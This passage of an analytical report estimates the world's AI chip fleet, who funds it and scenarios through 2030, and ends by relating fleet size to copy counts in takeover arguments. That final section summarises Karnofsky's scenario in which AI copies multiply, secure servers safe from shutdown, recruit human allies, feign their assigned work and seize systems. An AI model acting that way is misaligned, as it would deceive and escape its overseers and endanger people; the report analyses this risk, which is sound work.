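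Research may soon need even more chips, because developers increasingly use their own models to do it. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That rate can't last long, but it shows how quickly a developer can become one of its own largest users. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Mowshowitz interprets the filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of Anthropic's business plan.

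In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by 2027 the leading developer would use only about 20% of its compute to serve outside customers, with 35% going to research experiments and another 20% to synthetic data. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used about 27% of its compute to serve customers, even though they wanted more than it could supply.

### Who pays for the research

In Amodei's model, customers pay for both halves of a year's purchase, the half used for research and the half used to serve them. OpenAI's customers did not cover both in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue that year as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, figures that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. The operating loss of $20.9 billion was slightly more than the $19 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI spent on all research and development. Customers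 therefore paid for nearly everything except research, which investors funded.

Microsoft was both one of those investors and the main supplier, and it received close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion. Microsoft has said it spent more than $100 billion on OpenAI in total, including a $13 billion investment and the cost of building and running data centers, according to a news item on the page of The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*. An investor that also sells the capacity can recover part of its money as revenue, which makes it more patient than an outside shareholder.

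Anthropic used to depend on investors in the same way. In 2025 it had expenses of $9.7 billion and revenue of about $4.5 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on compute and infrastructure, including for research, according to Sacra. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025. So in about a year, Anthropic went from funding its research with investors' money to funding it with customers' money, while its chips were used for the same work.

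Anthropic still holds its investors' money as a reserve. Its $131 billion of cash is nearly as much as the $141 billion it has raised in total, by Mowshowitz's count.

Investors care about demand, but they accept a longer wait for it. Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, saying the money would help it expand compute for growing demand. OpenAI instead presented its larger stock of compute to investors as an advantage over Anthropic. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, thought OpenAI had been right to buy heavily, and Anthropic's shortage later in the year supports that view. In April, however, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's spending was putting buyers off its shares, and in the autumn the company raised far less than it had sought.

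A developer can therefore run a large research fleet for some years before its customers can pay for it, but only while investors expect those customers to arrive. So research is, for the most part, an exception to premise 1 only if that premise is limited to present customers.

### What the rest of the fleet does

Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five best-resourced frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. Its central estimates, in H100-equivalents, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They total 6.1 million, or 38% of a running fleet of 16 million, assuming chips take one quarter to install. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million were running and the five used about half. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially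 uncertain. DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

Epoch AI does not try to account fully for the other half. Cloud companies use some of it, perhaps 5% of the world total, to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Some also goes to smaller developers, to companies that run freely downloadable models, and to models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Most of these uses probably serve paying customers or are meant to attract them, so they fit premise 1 even though no frontier developer is involved.

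Meta makes money from its recommender systems by selling advertising, not by selling the recommendations. When someone opens Instagram, a recommender predicts how likely that person is to watch or click on each post or advertisement that could appear, and shows the ones with the best scores. Meta's recommenders are large transformers, the type of network behind language models. Meta trains them on thousands of chips, and they make trillions of recommendations a day. Advertisers pay Meta more than $200 billion a year for the attention these recommendations hold.

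Small improvements can justify a lot of hardware at that scale. If better ranking raised advertising revenue by 1%, Meta would gain $2 billion a year. That would rent about 170,000 H100-equivalents for a year at $1.34 per H100-equivalent-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes Meta pays for rented capacity. SemiAnalysis believes that making these systems larger still brings a good financial return. But further gains of 1% presumably get harder to find, and advertisers' budgets can't grow indefinitely.

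Epoch AI's models give a rough estimate of this use. At the end of 2025, Meta was running about 1.7 million of the H100-equivalents it owned. Its AI lab probably used a little over half of them, leaving about 0.8 million for ranking and other core business. Google was running about 3.4 million. Half served its cloud business, and DeepMind used perhaps 57% of the other half. Google used the remaining 0.7 million or so for work such as ad selection, translation and mapping.

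The two companies together devoted about 1.6 million H100-equivalents to such work, a tenth of the capacity running worldwide. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.8 million to about 2.1 million, because neither company publishes how it divides its capacity. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that total included spending unrelated to AI.

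This part of the fleet would survive a collapse in AI revenue better than any other, because its income comes from a market that was large before ChatGPT existed. It is not fully separate from the rest, because owners can move many of its chips to language models when those become more valuable. Meta has given its AI lab higher priority since 2025.

### Building ahead of customers

Some executives have said they would rather build too much than too little. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, Pichai said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater for Google than the risk of investing too much. He explained that the infrastructure has a long life and Google could use any excess elsewhere in the company. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but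 that being too slow and missing superintelligence was the greater risk.

Meta is the clearest case because it had hardly any AI customers. Its lab used about 1.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than Anthropic used for research, and advertising paid for nearly all of it. Google can do the same on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI, its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on a category of shared costs that is mostly AI research. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence that DeepMind used about a million H100-equivalents for research.

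Both companies still care about demand, though. On an earnings call in October 2025, Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence took longer than hoped, Meta would use the extra chips to improve advertising and recommendations. At worst, it would slow its building for a while and use its existing capacity as its needs grew. Pichai's argument is similar. Both men could give less weight to AI customers because their companies had another business that could use the chips.

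SpaceX, which now owns xAI, built the Colossus data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, mainly to train and run its own models. By mid-2026 they held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and that year SpaceX began renting its surplus capacity to other AI companies. Its contract with Anthropic is worth up to $15 billion a year. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, and the startup Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month. At full rates, the three contracts come to about $28 billion a year.

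Colossus shows that a company can install hundreds of thousands of chips before it has customers for them, and that it will quickly look for customers when someone is willing to pay. In a glut, SpaceX would not have found anyone to rent the capacity at those prices. Meta, which may also start renting out capacity, would face the same problem.

It is hard to say how much of this was overbuilding. Axios reported that the hyperscalers' capital spending would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026 and that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand. One rough measure is the compute used by Meta's and SpaceX's labs, the two with wealthy parent companies and comparatively few customers. They used 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, another tenth of the running fleet.

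Profits from other businesses also can't fund this growth indefinitely. Epoch AI notes that capital spending already takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits and has been growing about 70% a year. Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026. Another year of 70% growth would take that to about $230 billion, more than its 2025 advertising revenue. Strategic spending can bring construction forward by a few years, but spending at this scale soon needs new revenue.

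### State money and state permission

Governments need customers less than any other buyers do, and only state money puts chips in places where no company expects to earn a return. News reports about national AI projects often mix capacity that a government pays for with capacity that it merely allows. For example, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented their Stargate data-center plan at the White House in January 2025, but private companies were to provide the money, up to $500 billion. Governments can also use export licenses and building permits to determine where chips go and how soon, without paying for the chips.

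Regional spending sets an upper limit on the state share. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) gives spending on AI servers and storage by region. IDC does not separate public from private buyers, so the state shares in the table are illustrative assumptions.

| Region | Spending, first quarter of 2026 | Assumed state share | State spending |
|---|---|---|---|
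| United States | $67.9 billion | 1% | $0.7 billion |
| China | $7.8 billion | 33% | $2.6 billion |
| Asia-Pacific without China and Japan | $5.8 billion | 10% | $0.6 billion |
| Western Europe | $5.1 billion | 10% | $0.5 billion |
| Middle East and Africa | $1.1 billion | 100% | $1.1 billion |
| World | $89.7 billion | 6% | $5.5 billion |

Even if governments had paid for everything in China, Western Europe, the Middle East and Africa, their share of the quarter's spending would have been 16%. All countries outside the United States accounted for only 24%. A government share above 25% would therefore require the American government to be a major buyer, and there is little sign that it is. One quarter's spending is a rough guide to installed capacity, but it suggests that governments had paid for about a million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025.

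### China's idle data centers

China is the best-known example of building AI capacity without customers. After ChatGPT appeared, local governments backed many AI data centers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 of the new centers were running by the end of 2024. It cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. In July 2025 Reuters reported utilization of 20% to 30% and an official plan for a national network to sell the surplus.

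The centers lacked paying customers for several reasons. Some investors came from real estate and other trades and knew little about AI. Others wanted the subsidized land, power and loans that came with a project. Many centers were in remote provinces where power was cheap, and their builders had designed them for training, but demand was moving toward inference, which works better close to users.

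These reports support the idea that state backing can add chips nobody is using, but they don't show a vast hidden reserve. Announced projects are not necessarily operating, and many of the idle centers held modest numbers of older or mismatched chips that a frontier developer would struggle to combine. The reports are also more than a year old, and the worldwide shortage of 2026 may have filled some of the centers.

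Private companies probably account for most of China's spending. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, secured a $30 billion loan in September 2026, according to a news item on the page of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The loan is almost as large as China's annual spending would be at the first quarter's pace, although ByteDance also spends abroad. A component shortage could delay the developer DeepSeek's planned order of Huawei chips, according to the same page. China may therefore have idle chips in some places while developers elsewhere can't get enough of the right ones.

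By mid-2025, Chinese government planners were responding to the empty data centers by reviewing the sector and trying to curb weak projects. They reacted more slowly than a lender would have.

### The Gulf, Europe and the United States

The gap between announced and operating capacity is widest in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the state-linked company G42 would build. The first 200 megawatts, 4% of the total, were due in 2026. At the 2026 cost of more than $60 billion a gigawatt, the full campus would cost over $300 billion. IDC put AI infrastructure spending across the Middle East and Africa at $1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times the level a year earlier. It attributes the growth to a small number of large government-backed deals and warns that the conflict involving Iran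 could delay other deals.

Gulf governments also need American permission to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The combined limit is about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the fleet then running. In September 2026 G42 was considering American ownership to protect its access to chips, The Information reported. The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is for OpenAI's use, so the state money there is partly a bet on AI customers.

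The European Commission announced €20 billion in February 2025 for AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Five of them would hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if they used Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The largest public machine in operation, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips comparable to the H100. The Commission expects private partners, who will want customers, to pay for most of the gigafactories.

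The American government's El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at a laboratory in California, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a much larger joint project with Nvidia and Oracle. It was to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to around 250,000 H100s. El Capitan made up about 0.3% of the world's running fleet at the end of 2025, and Solstice would have added about 1.6%.

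The military mostly pays for AI like any other customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such purchases are small compared with Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter.

Secret capacity is harder to rule out, but most of it would have to use chips from Nvidia, AMD or a few other suppliers. Epoch AI bases its world total mainly on those suppliers' sales, so a hidden military fleet would mostly be counted already and would affect who controls the chips more than the total number.

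### How large a fleet could exist without broad adoption

The table adds up the exceptions at the end of 2025. To avoid double counting, it lists everything at Meta's and SpaceX's labs as strategic spending and includes only research for the other three developers.

| Use | H100-equivalents | Share of running fleet | Main source of money in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 million | 10% | Investors |
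| Research at Google DeepMind | 1.0 million | 6% | Google's other businesses |
| All work at Meta's and SpaceX's labs | 1.6 million | 10% | Advertising and investors |
| Ranking and other internal work at Google and Meta | 1.6 million | 10% | Advertising |
| State-funded capacity | 1.0 million | 6% | Governments |
| Total | 6.8 million | 42% | |

About two fifths of the running fleet therefore did not depend directly on paying AI customers. The total could easily be off by 2 million either way, and it leaves out free users. If half of OpenAI's inference compute served free users, that would add another 0.4 million, though many companies offer free services to win paying customers later.

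If the stock of AI chips reaches about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and the share built or used without paying AI customers has not changed, that share would be roughly 22 million, more than the world had bought in total by the end of 2025. The share has probably fallen, however, because customer revenue now covers Anthropic's research and SpaceX has rented out part of Colossus.

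Most of these chips still exist because someone expects AI to earn money. If investors and technology companies stopped expecting this, the first three rows would shrink over time, and only ranking and state-funded capacity would have an independent source of money. Those two came to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, or 16% of the running fleet. The same share of the larger stock would be between 8 and 9 million. Advertising companies and governments could buy more used chips cheaply in a slump, but they would have little reason to buy tens of millions.

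A fleet of around 20 million H100-equivalents could exist without broad paid adoption as long as investors and profitable technology companies keep believing that adoption will come. Without that belief, other buyers would probably maintain fewer than 10 million. Either fleet could run AI copies if its owners switched the chips to that work.

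## High and low scenarios for AI computing through 2030

If companies kept spending on chips at the 2026 rate, the world's fleet would reach about 320 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, assuming that chips become 30% more cost-effective each year and that nobody retires any. Buyers who don't need AI customers could pay for only a small fraction of such a fleet. Forecasts of AI computing are therefore also forecasts of paying demand, although few forecasters say how much revenue they expect. Readers can estimate that revenue roughly from the forecasters' spending figures, because owners must earn back the hardware's price while it is still useful.

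### The revenue that $1 trillion a year requires

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on AI chips and data centers every year from 2026, close to the actual 2026 level, and everything they buy lasts five years. Accountants spread the cost over those five years as depreciation, so each year's purchases add $200 billion a year to the total. Total depreciation is $200 billion in 2026 and $400 billion in 2027. It reaches $1 trillion in 2030, when five years of purchases are in use, and stays there as new assets replace old ones.

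Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. If depreciation (D) is the only direct cost and the margin is m, the revenue needed is

R = D/(1 − m).

With $1 trillion of depreciation and a 50% margin, revenue must be $2 trillion a year.

Revenue of $2 trillion a year would be more than eleven times the roughly $175 billion a year that the generative AI industry was earning in June 2026. Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with almost 1% of world output, so customers would be spending nearly 2% of world output on AI. To reach that level by mid-2030, revenue would have to grow about 84% a year, passing $320 billion in mid-2027, $590 billion in mid-2028 and $1.1 trillion in mid-2029. OpenAI and Anthropic grew much faster than that in 2025, but from a far smaller base. At 50% a year, the industry would earn less than $900 billion in 2030.

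The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes the basic calculation in one way.

| Assumption | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Basic calculation | $2.0 trillion |
| Owners also pay to run the data centers | about $2.2 trillion |
| The chip owner takes a 30% margin and the AI developer a 50% margin | $2.9 trillion |
| 40% of spending goes on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years | $1.4 trillion |
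| Half the computing serves customers, at three dollars of revenue per dollar of cost | $1.5 trillion |
| Half the computing serves customers, at a 50% margin | $1.0 trillion |

The second row uses Epoch AI's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity costs $0.9 billion a year to operate. The fifth uses the ratio from Amodei's model. In the last row, the profit from serving customers pays for the research computing and leaves nothing for salaries or shareholders, so $1 trillion is close to the minimum.

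### The International Energy Agency's four cases

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its members on energy policy, forecasts how much electricity data centers will use. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (April 2026) describes a central projection and three alternatives.

In the central projection, the Base Case, data centers use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Those built mainly for AI use 465 TWh of this, more than triple their 2025 consumption. By 2030 operators are adding around 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year, not counting power for cooling.

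In the Lift-Off Case, AI adoption is faster, and suppliers gradually overcome shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections. In the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower, AI companies struggle to earn money and investors pull back. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI is the same as in the Base Case, but more efficient models use less electricity. Low electricity use in 2030 would therefore not by itself show that paying demand was weaker than expected.

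The forecast has changed little since April 2025, when the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 TWh for 2030. Consumption grew 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's expectations, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. But consumption at AI-focused data centers grew 50%, about twice the average yearly rate the Base Case projects through 2030. If they kept growing at 50%, they would use more than 1,100 TWh in 2030, exceeding the Base Case figure for all data centers. In November 2026 the IEA still said data-center energy demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*.

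The Base Case looks low in dollar terms. The IEA expects investment in data centers of all kinds to total $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. AI spending alone was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and JPMorgan, a bank that earns fees from financing such projects, expects nearly $1.4 trillion in 2027. If both figures are right, only about $1.5 trillion of the IEA's total would remain for 2028 through 2030, and average annual investment would have to fall by more than half from its 2027 level.

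The IEA was cautious largely because of shortages. It reported that factories could make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Data from later in 2026 suggest faster building, with nearly 34 gigawatts of data-center capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest US state markets alone. Some of that capacity will open late, and operators fill new buildings with servers gradually, so the gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks.

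Even the Base Case implies a large increase in computing power. The IEA finds that leading AI chips have been doing 30% to 40% more work per watt each year. If the whole fleet improves at that rate while its electricity use triples, its computing power will grow 11-fold to 16-fold in five years, from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to between 220 million and 320 million.

### Amodei's path to 300 gigawatts

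In the February interview with Patel, Amodei described much faster growth, with the industry building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, 30 to 40 in 2027, perhaps 100 in 2028 and perhaps 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, he worked out in his head that the industry would be spending multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. The four years would add about 450 gigawatts in total, which would cost roughly $4.5 trillion to $6.8 trillion a year at his prices.

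Builders also need most of the money up front. Estimates of the cost per gigawatt range from Epoch AI's $38 billion to more than $60 billion. Building 300 gigawatts in one year would cost between $11 trillion and $18 trillion, or 10% to 16% of the world's output in 2026. At full load, the 450 gigawatts would use four times as much electricity as the IEA expects all data centers to use in 2030.

The US construction figures are consistent with Amodei's path through 2027. Keeping to that path in later years would be much harder because suppliers take so long to expand. The IEA estimates that a new chip factory takes about two years to start production, while transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines around five. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. To add 300 gigawatts in 2029, the industry would need to have placed many of those orders by the end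 of 2026.

Amodei found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions of dollars before 2030. On the slowest path he considered plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028, and AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" then raises it to trillions within two years. Industry revenue was ahead of that path by mid-2026, at close to $200 billion a year. But the path still depends on a tenfold jump at the end, which nobody can extrapolate from current customers.

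### Why fourfold growth can't last in an ordinary economy

The leading developers have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI points out that they can do so only while others hold capacity for them to take over.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, roughly the growth rates of 2025, their share rises by a third each year. It reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in about five. This is a simple illustration from Epoch AI, whose estimates of each developer's share are tentative. If Google and Meta expand their AI labs just as quickly, the capacity available for this growth will run out sooner.

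After that, the leading developers can quadruple their computing power each year only if the whole industry does the same. Buyers would have to purchase four times as much computing power each year as the year before. Because chips provide about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, annual spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold (4/1.3). Epoch AI says more cautiously that spending would have to more than double each year.

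Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of spending in 2027. By 2030, spending would reach $8 trillion if it doubled every year, or $29 trillion, about a quarter of the world's output in 2026, if it grew 3.1-fold every year. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the economy dramatically.

Amodei similarly told Patel that AI might raise economic growth to between 10% and 20% a year, but that he did not expect the economy to triple annually as computing power had been doing. If computing became most of what the economy produced, the size of the economy would limit computing's growth. At 20% annual growth, world output would roughly double between 2026 and 2030, and $29 trillion would still be about an eighth of it.

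The limit would slow the leading developers' growth without stopping it, because they would keep adding chips with steady spending, and newer chips do more work. OpenAI has already forecast slightly slower growth. It expected "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean 2.5-fold annual growth in power capacity, down from threefold. In November 2026, however, Epoch AI found that spending on computing was still growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

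### GATE: an economy in which AI pays for its own growth

Epoch AI had already built a mathematical model of how AI might speed up the economy enough to pay for its own expansion. *GATE* (2025) describes this Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model.

GATE begins with investment in chips and in hardware and software research. This investment produces effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Using more of it for training lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do now, and using more for inference provides more digital workers for each task. AI, human workers and other capital then produce the economy's output. People consume some of that output and invest some in more AI, which repeats the cycle.

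An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The planner invests another dollar in AI when the future consumption it makes possible is worth more than the dollar of consumption people give up today. The planner builds more when the returns from automation are higher.

A simpler calculation shows when such a loop can sustain itself. Suppose each dollar of chips adds r dollars of output a year for five years, and people reinvest a share s of that output in chips. Each dollar then leads to 5rs dollars of later investment. If r is 0.5 and s is 0.2, that is 50 cents, and growth fades unless money comes from elsewhere. If r is 2 and s is unchanged, each round of investment is twice as large as the last. In GATE the return is not fixed. Tasks that still need people can hold back output, and expanding quickly is expensive.

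GATE's planner counts every benefit to the economy, while a company earns only what its customers pay. In the standard version, the planner also knows in advance how well AI will work and can't go bankrupt. Epoch AI provides an optional setting for uncertainty, which it expects to reduce investment, and another in which the planner undervalues the wider benefits of research. GATE is therefore better for estimating what AI investment could be worth to society than for predicting what lenders will finance.

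GATE only partly supports premise 2, that the fleet follows adoption. The planner can build well before AI is doing much work, because it foresees the returns. But investment can keep growing rapidly only if AI takes over a growing share of the economy's work.

### The bull case and the bear case

William Blair (2026), an asset manager that sells growth-stock funds, makes the bull case. It expects several causes of token demand to multiply one another. The number of users could grow severalfold, the frequency of use a hundredfold, and the tokens in each interaction a millionfold or more as agents replace simple chats. Supply can't grow nearly as fast, because it depends on a few chip designers, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and slow construction. Providers could then charge enough to earn a return on their hardware. William Blair says "the era of subsidized tokens is ending" and compares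 providers to Uber, which subsidized rides for years before its first full-year profit in 2023.

Multiplying those numbers gives more than hundred-million-fold growth, which no fleet could serve, so they are not a usable forecast. The comparison with Uber is also doubtful. William Blair believes that cloud companies sell inference near or below cost, but Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers. When a company already charges so much more than its costs, there is less reason to expect a large price rise.

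Pessimists think companies are spending on AI much faster than they can earn the money back. The IEA reported that this worry had spread among investors since late 2025. Neo-clouds, the newer companies that rent out AI chips, more than doubled in market value between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. The largest technology companies were on course to put nearly all the cash from their operations into capital spending in 2026, leaving them more dependent on lenders. Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028.

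One of the IEA's calculations gives some support to skeptics of AI demand. Ten billion AI queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year at a generous one watt-hour each, less than 1% of what data centers used in 2025. At the same rate, the 465 TWh that the Base Case projects for AI-focused data centers in 2030 would be enough for more than a trillion queries a day, or about 150 for every person on Earth. Chatbots alone can't use that much, so training, video and agents would have to use most of it. The IEA notes that AI companies have not said how they will divide their planned capacity among these uses.

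High chip rents in 2026 don't establish that the high scenario is right, because a memory shortage can keep rents high even when demand is growing only moderately. The IEA expects that shortage to last until at least late 2027. If rents for older chips stay high after new memory factories open and deliveries increase, that will be evidence for the high scenario. Falling rents would be evidence for the low scenario, especially if industry revenue in mid-2028 were well below $590 billion, the level consistent with growth to $2 trillion. Lower token prices would not be enough to confirm the low scenario, since customers might buy so many more tokens that revenue still grew.

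### The scenarios compared

In the table, "needed" marks revenue calculated with a five-year asset life and a 50% margin. The forecasters did not publish those figures.

| Scenario | Spending or capacity around 2030 | Yearly revenue | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA Headwinds Case | Below the Base Case | No figure; AI companies struggle to earn money | Revenue keeps growing by 80% or more a year |
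| IEA Base Case | About 20 gigawatts of AI servers added a year; $3.9 trillion invested over 2026–2030 | $1.6 trillion needed | Investment stays at $1 trillion a year or more |
| SemiAnalysis, revised in November 2026 | $923 billion on accelerators in 2030 | $1.4 trillion needed for accelerators alone | Investors' expectations of AI revenue change sharply |
| Flat spending | $1 trillion a year | $2 trillion needed | Revenue growth falls well below 80% a year |
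| IEA Lift-Off Case | Close to the Base Case at first, with more growth after 2030 | No figure; customers adopt AI faster | Shortages of memory, equipment and grid connections persist |
| William Blair | No figure for 2030; nearly $650 billion at four companies in 2026 | No figure; token prices rise enough to repay the investment | Models become more efficient faster than customers find new uses |
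| Amodei | 300 gigawatts added in 2029 | Trillions of dollars before 2030 | Revenue comes a year late, or suppliers can't expand in time |
| Leading developers keep growing fourfold a year | $8 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030 | More than $6 trillion needed | The world economy keeps growing at its usual pace |

The flat-spending scenario needs no economic transformation, yet its fleet would be about six times as large at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Customers would have to spend nearly 2% of world output on AI, which is a lot, but only about 4% of the $50 trillion a year that people earn in wages. Continued fourfold growth would need revenue of at least 6% of 2026 world output. AI companies probably could not earn that much unless AI were doing a large part of the economy's work.

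## From fleet size to the number of AI copies in takeover arguments

The number of AI copies matters most in takeover arguments when each copy is only about as able as a skilled person. One such copy acting against human wishes would be a problem for a company's security team, but a hundred million working together would far outnumber the world's armies.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asks whether AI systems with human-like abilities could overthrow humanity if they were already coordinating to do so, and leaves aside why they might try.

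The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapted figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first human-level system arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run a single copy for

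10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

It could equally run 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then multiply by earning money as programmers or traders to rent more hardware, and by looking for ways to run on less of it. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly bring their number into the billions. People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need some that were safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies who would rent servers in their own names, or make it look as if they were still doing their assigned work. From there they could develop weapons or take over other people's computer systems. Karnofsky admits that this last stage is speculative, and the arithmetic is not evidence for it.

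An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would have needed about a year at full speed to perform the 10^30 operations in this example's training run. If training takes a year, Karnofsky's 300 million copies require one developer to have as much computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025. That would be only a twentieth of the world's fleet in the flat-spending scenario for 2030.

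### Whose hardware each estimate counts

Other estimates count different hardware. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden (2023) explains why training hardware can run so many copies. A larger model needs more arithmetic for each token, and developers usually train it on more tokens too, so training cost grows with roughly the square of the model's size. The cost of generating a token grows only in proportion to size. Suppose a model has p weights and trains on 20 tokens per weight for N seconds. A training token takes about three times as much arithmetic as a generated one, so when training ends, the same hardware can generate

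3 × 20 × p / N tokens a second.

Finnveden considered a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of 2023. It would have about 11 trillion weights, and those chips could generate roughly 23 million tokens a second, enough to run about half a million copies at 50 tokens a second each. Finnveden treats this as a rough lower bound. A smaller model would need less computing power to run, so the same chips could run more copies, and a larger model would need more chips to train.

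Finnveden drew a fairly reassuring conclusion from the large number of copies. Together, AI systems could do more research than people while each copy was still worse than a human expert. People could check the work of such copies more easily, because a single step would rarely contain an idea that no human could have had. But he expects more capable systems to follow soon afterward, so the advantage would be temporary.

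*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) estimates how many copies of Llama 3 Meta could run on the cluster that trained it. Meta trained the model, which has 70 billion weights, on about 24,000 H100s. Each chip can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with that model, so at 40 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies as soon as training ended. This is a compute overhang on the scale of one developer, and it doesn't depend on customer demand as long as someone pays for the training cluster. The rest of the world's fleet is a much larger potential overhang, but a developer or an escaped AI would first have to gain access to it, for example by outbidding other users.

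In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that the inference fleets expected by the time human-level AI arrives could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He thought they could soon afterward run them at more than ten times human speed. He assumed that the cost per token would stay flat as models improved.

*Counting AGIs* bases its estimates mostly on one company's chips. In one of its methods, the leading company has 102 million H100-equivalents in 2030, nearly a third of the world's fleet in the flat-spending scenario, and runs a model 100 times the size of GPT-4. Each H100-equivalent then generates only 2.56 tokens a second. The company's total of 261 million tokens a second would support about 7.5 million copies running at 35 tokens a second each.

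| Estimate | Hardware counted | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | One developer's training hardware, around 2036 | 300 million for a year |
| Finnveden | A quarter of the world's AI chips in 2023 | About 500,000 |
| *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* | One Meta training cluster | About 1.2 million |
| Aschenbrenner | Inference fleets when human-level AI arrives | Perhaps 100 million human-equivalents |
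| *Counting AGIs* | Mostly one company, in various years | Tens of thousands to hundreds of millions |

The estimates differ so widely mainly because they are based on different amounts of hardware and different model sizes. They don't contradict one another, but quoting one without saying whose chips it includes is misleading.

### How many copies the 2025 fleet could run

The estimates for existing chips use Epoch AI's capacity range for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that users would accept no fewer than 35 output tokens a second, close to the speed of several leading models at the time. Dividing total output per second by 35 gives the number of copies that could run at once. The last two columns show how many days' work that output could provide each day if one day's work takes 1 million or 25 million output tokens.

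| Context per request | Output per second | Copies at once | Days' work at 1 million tokens | Days' work at 25 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 43 million | 1.7 million |
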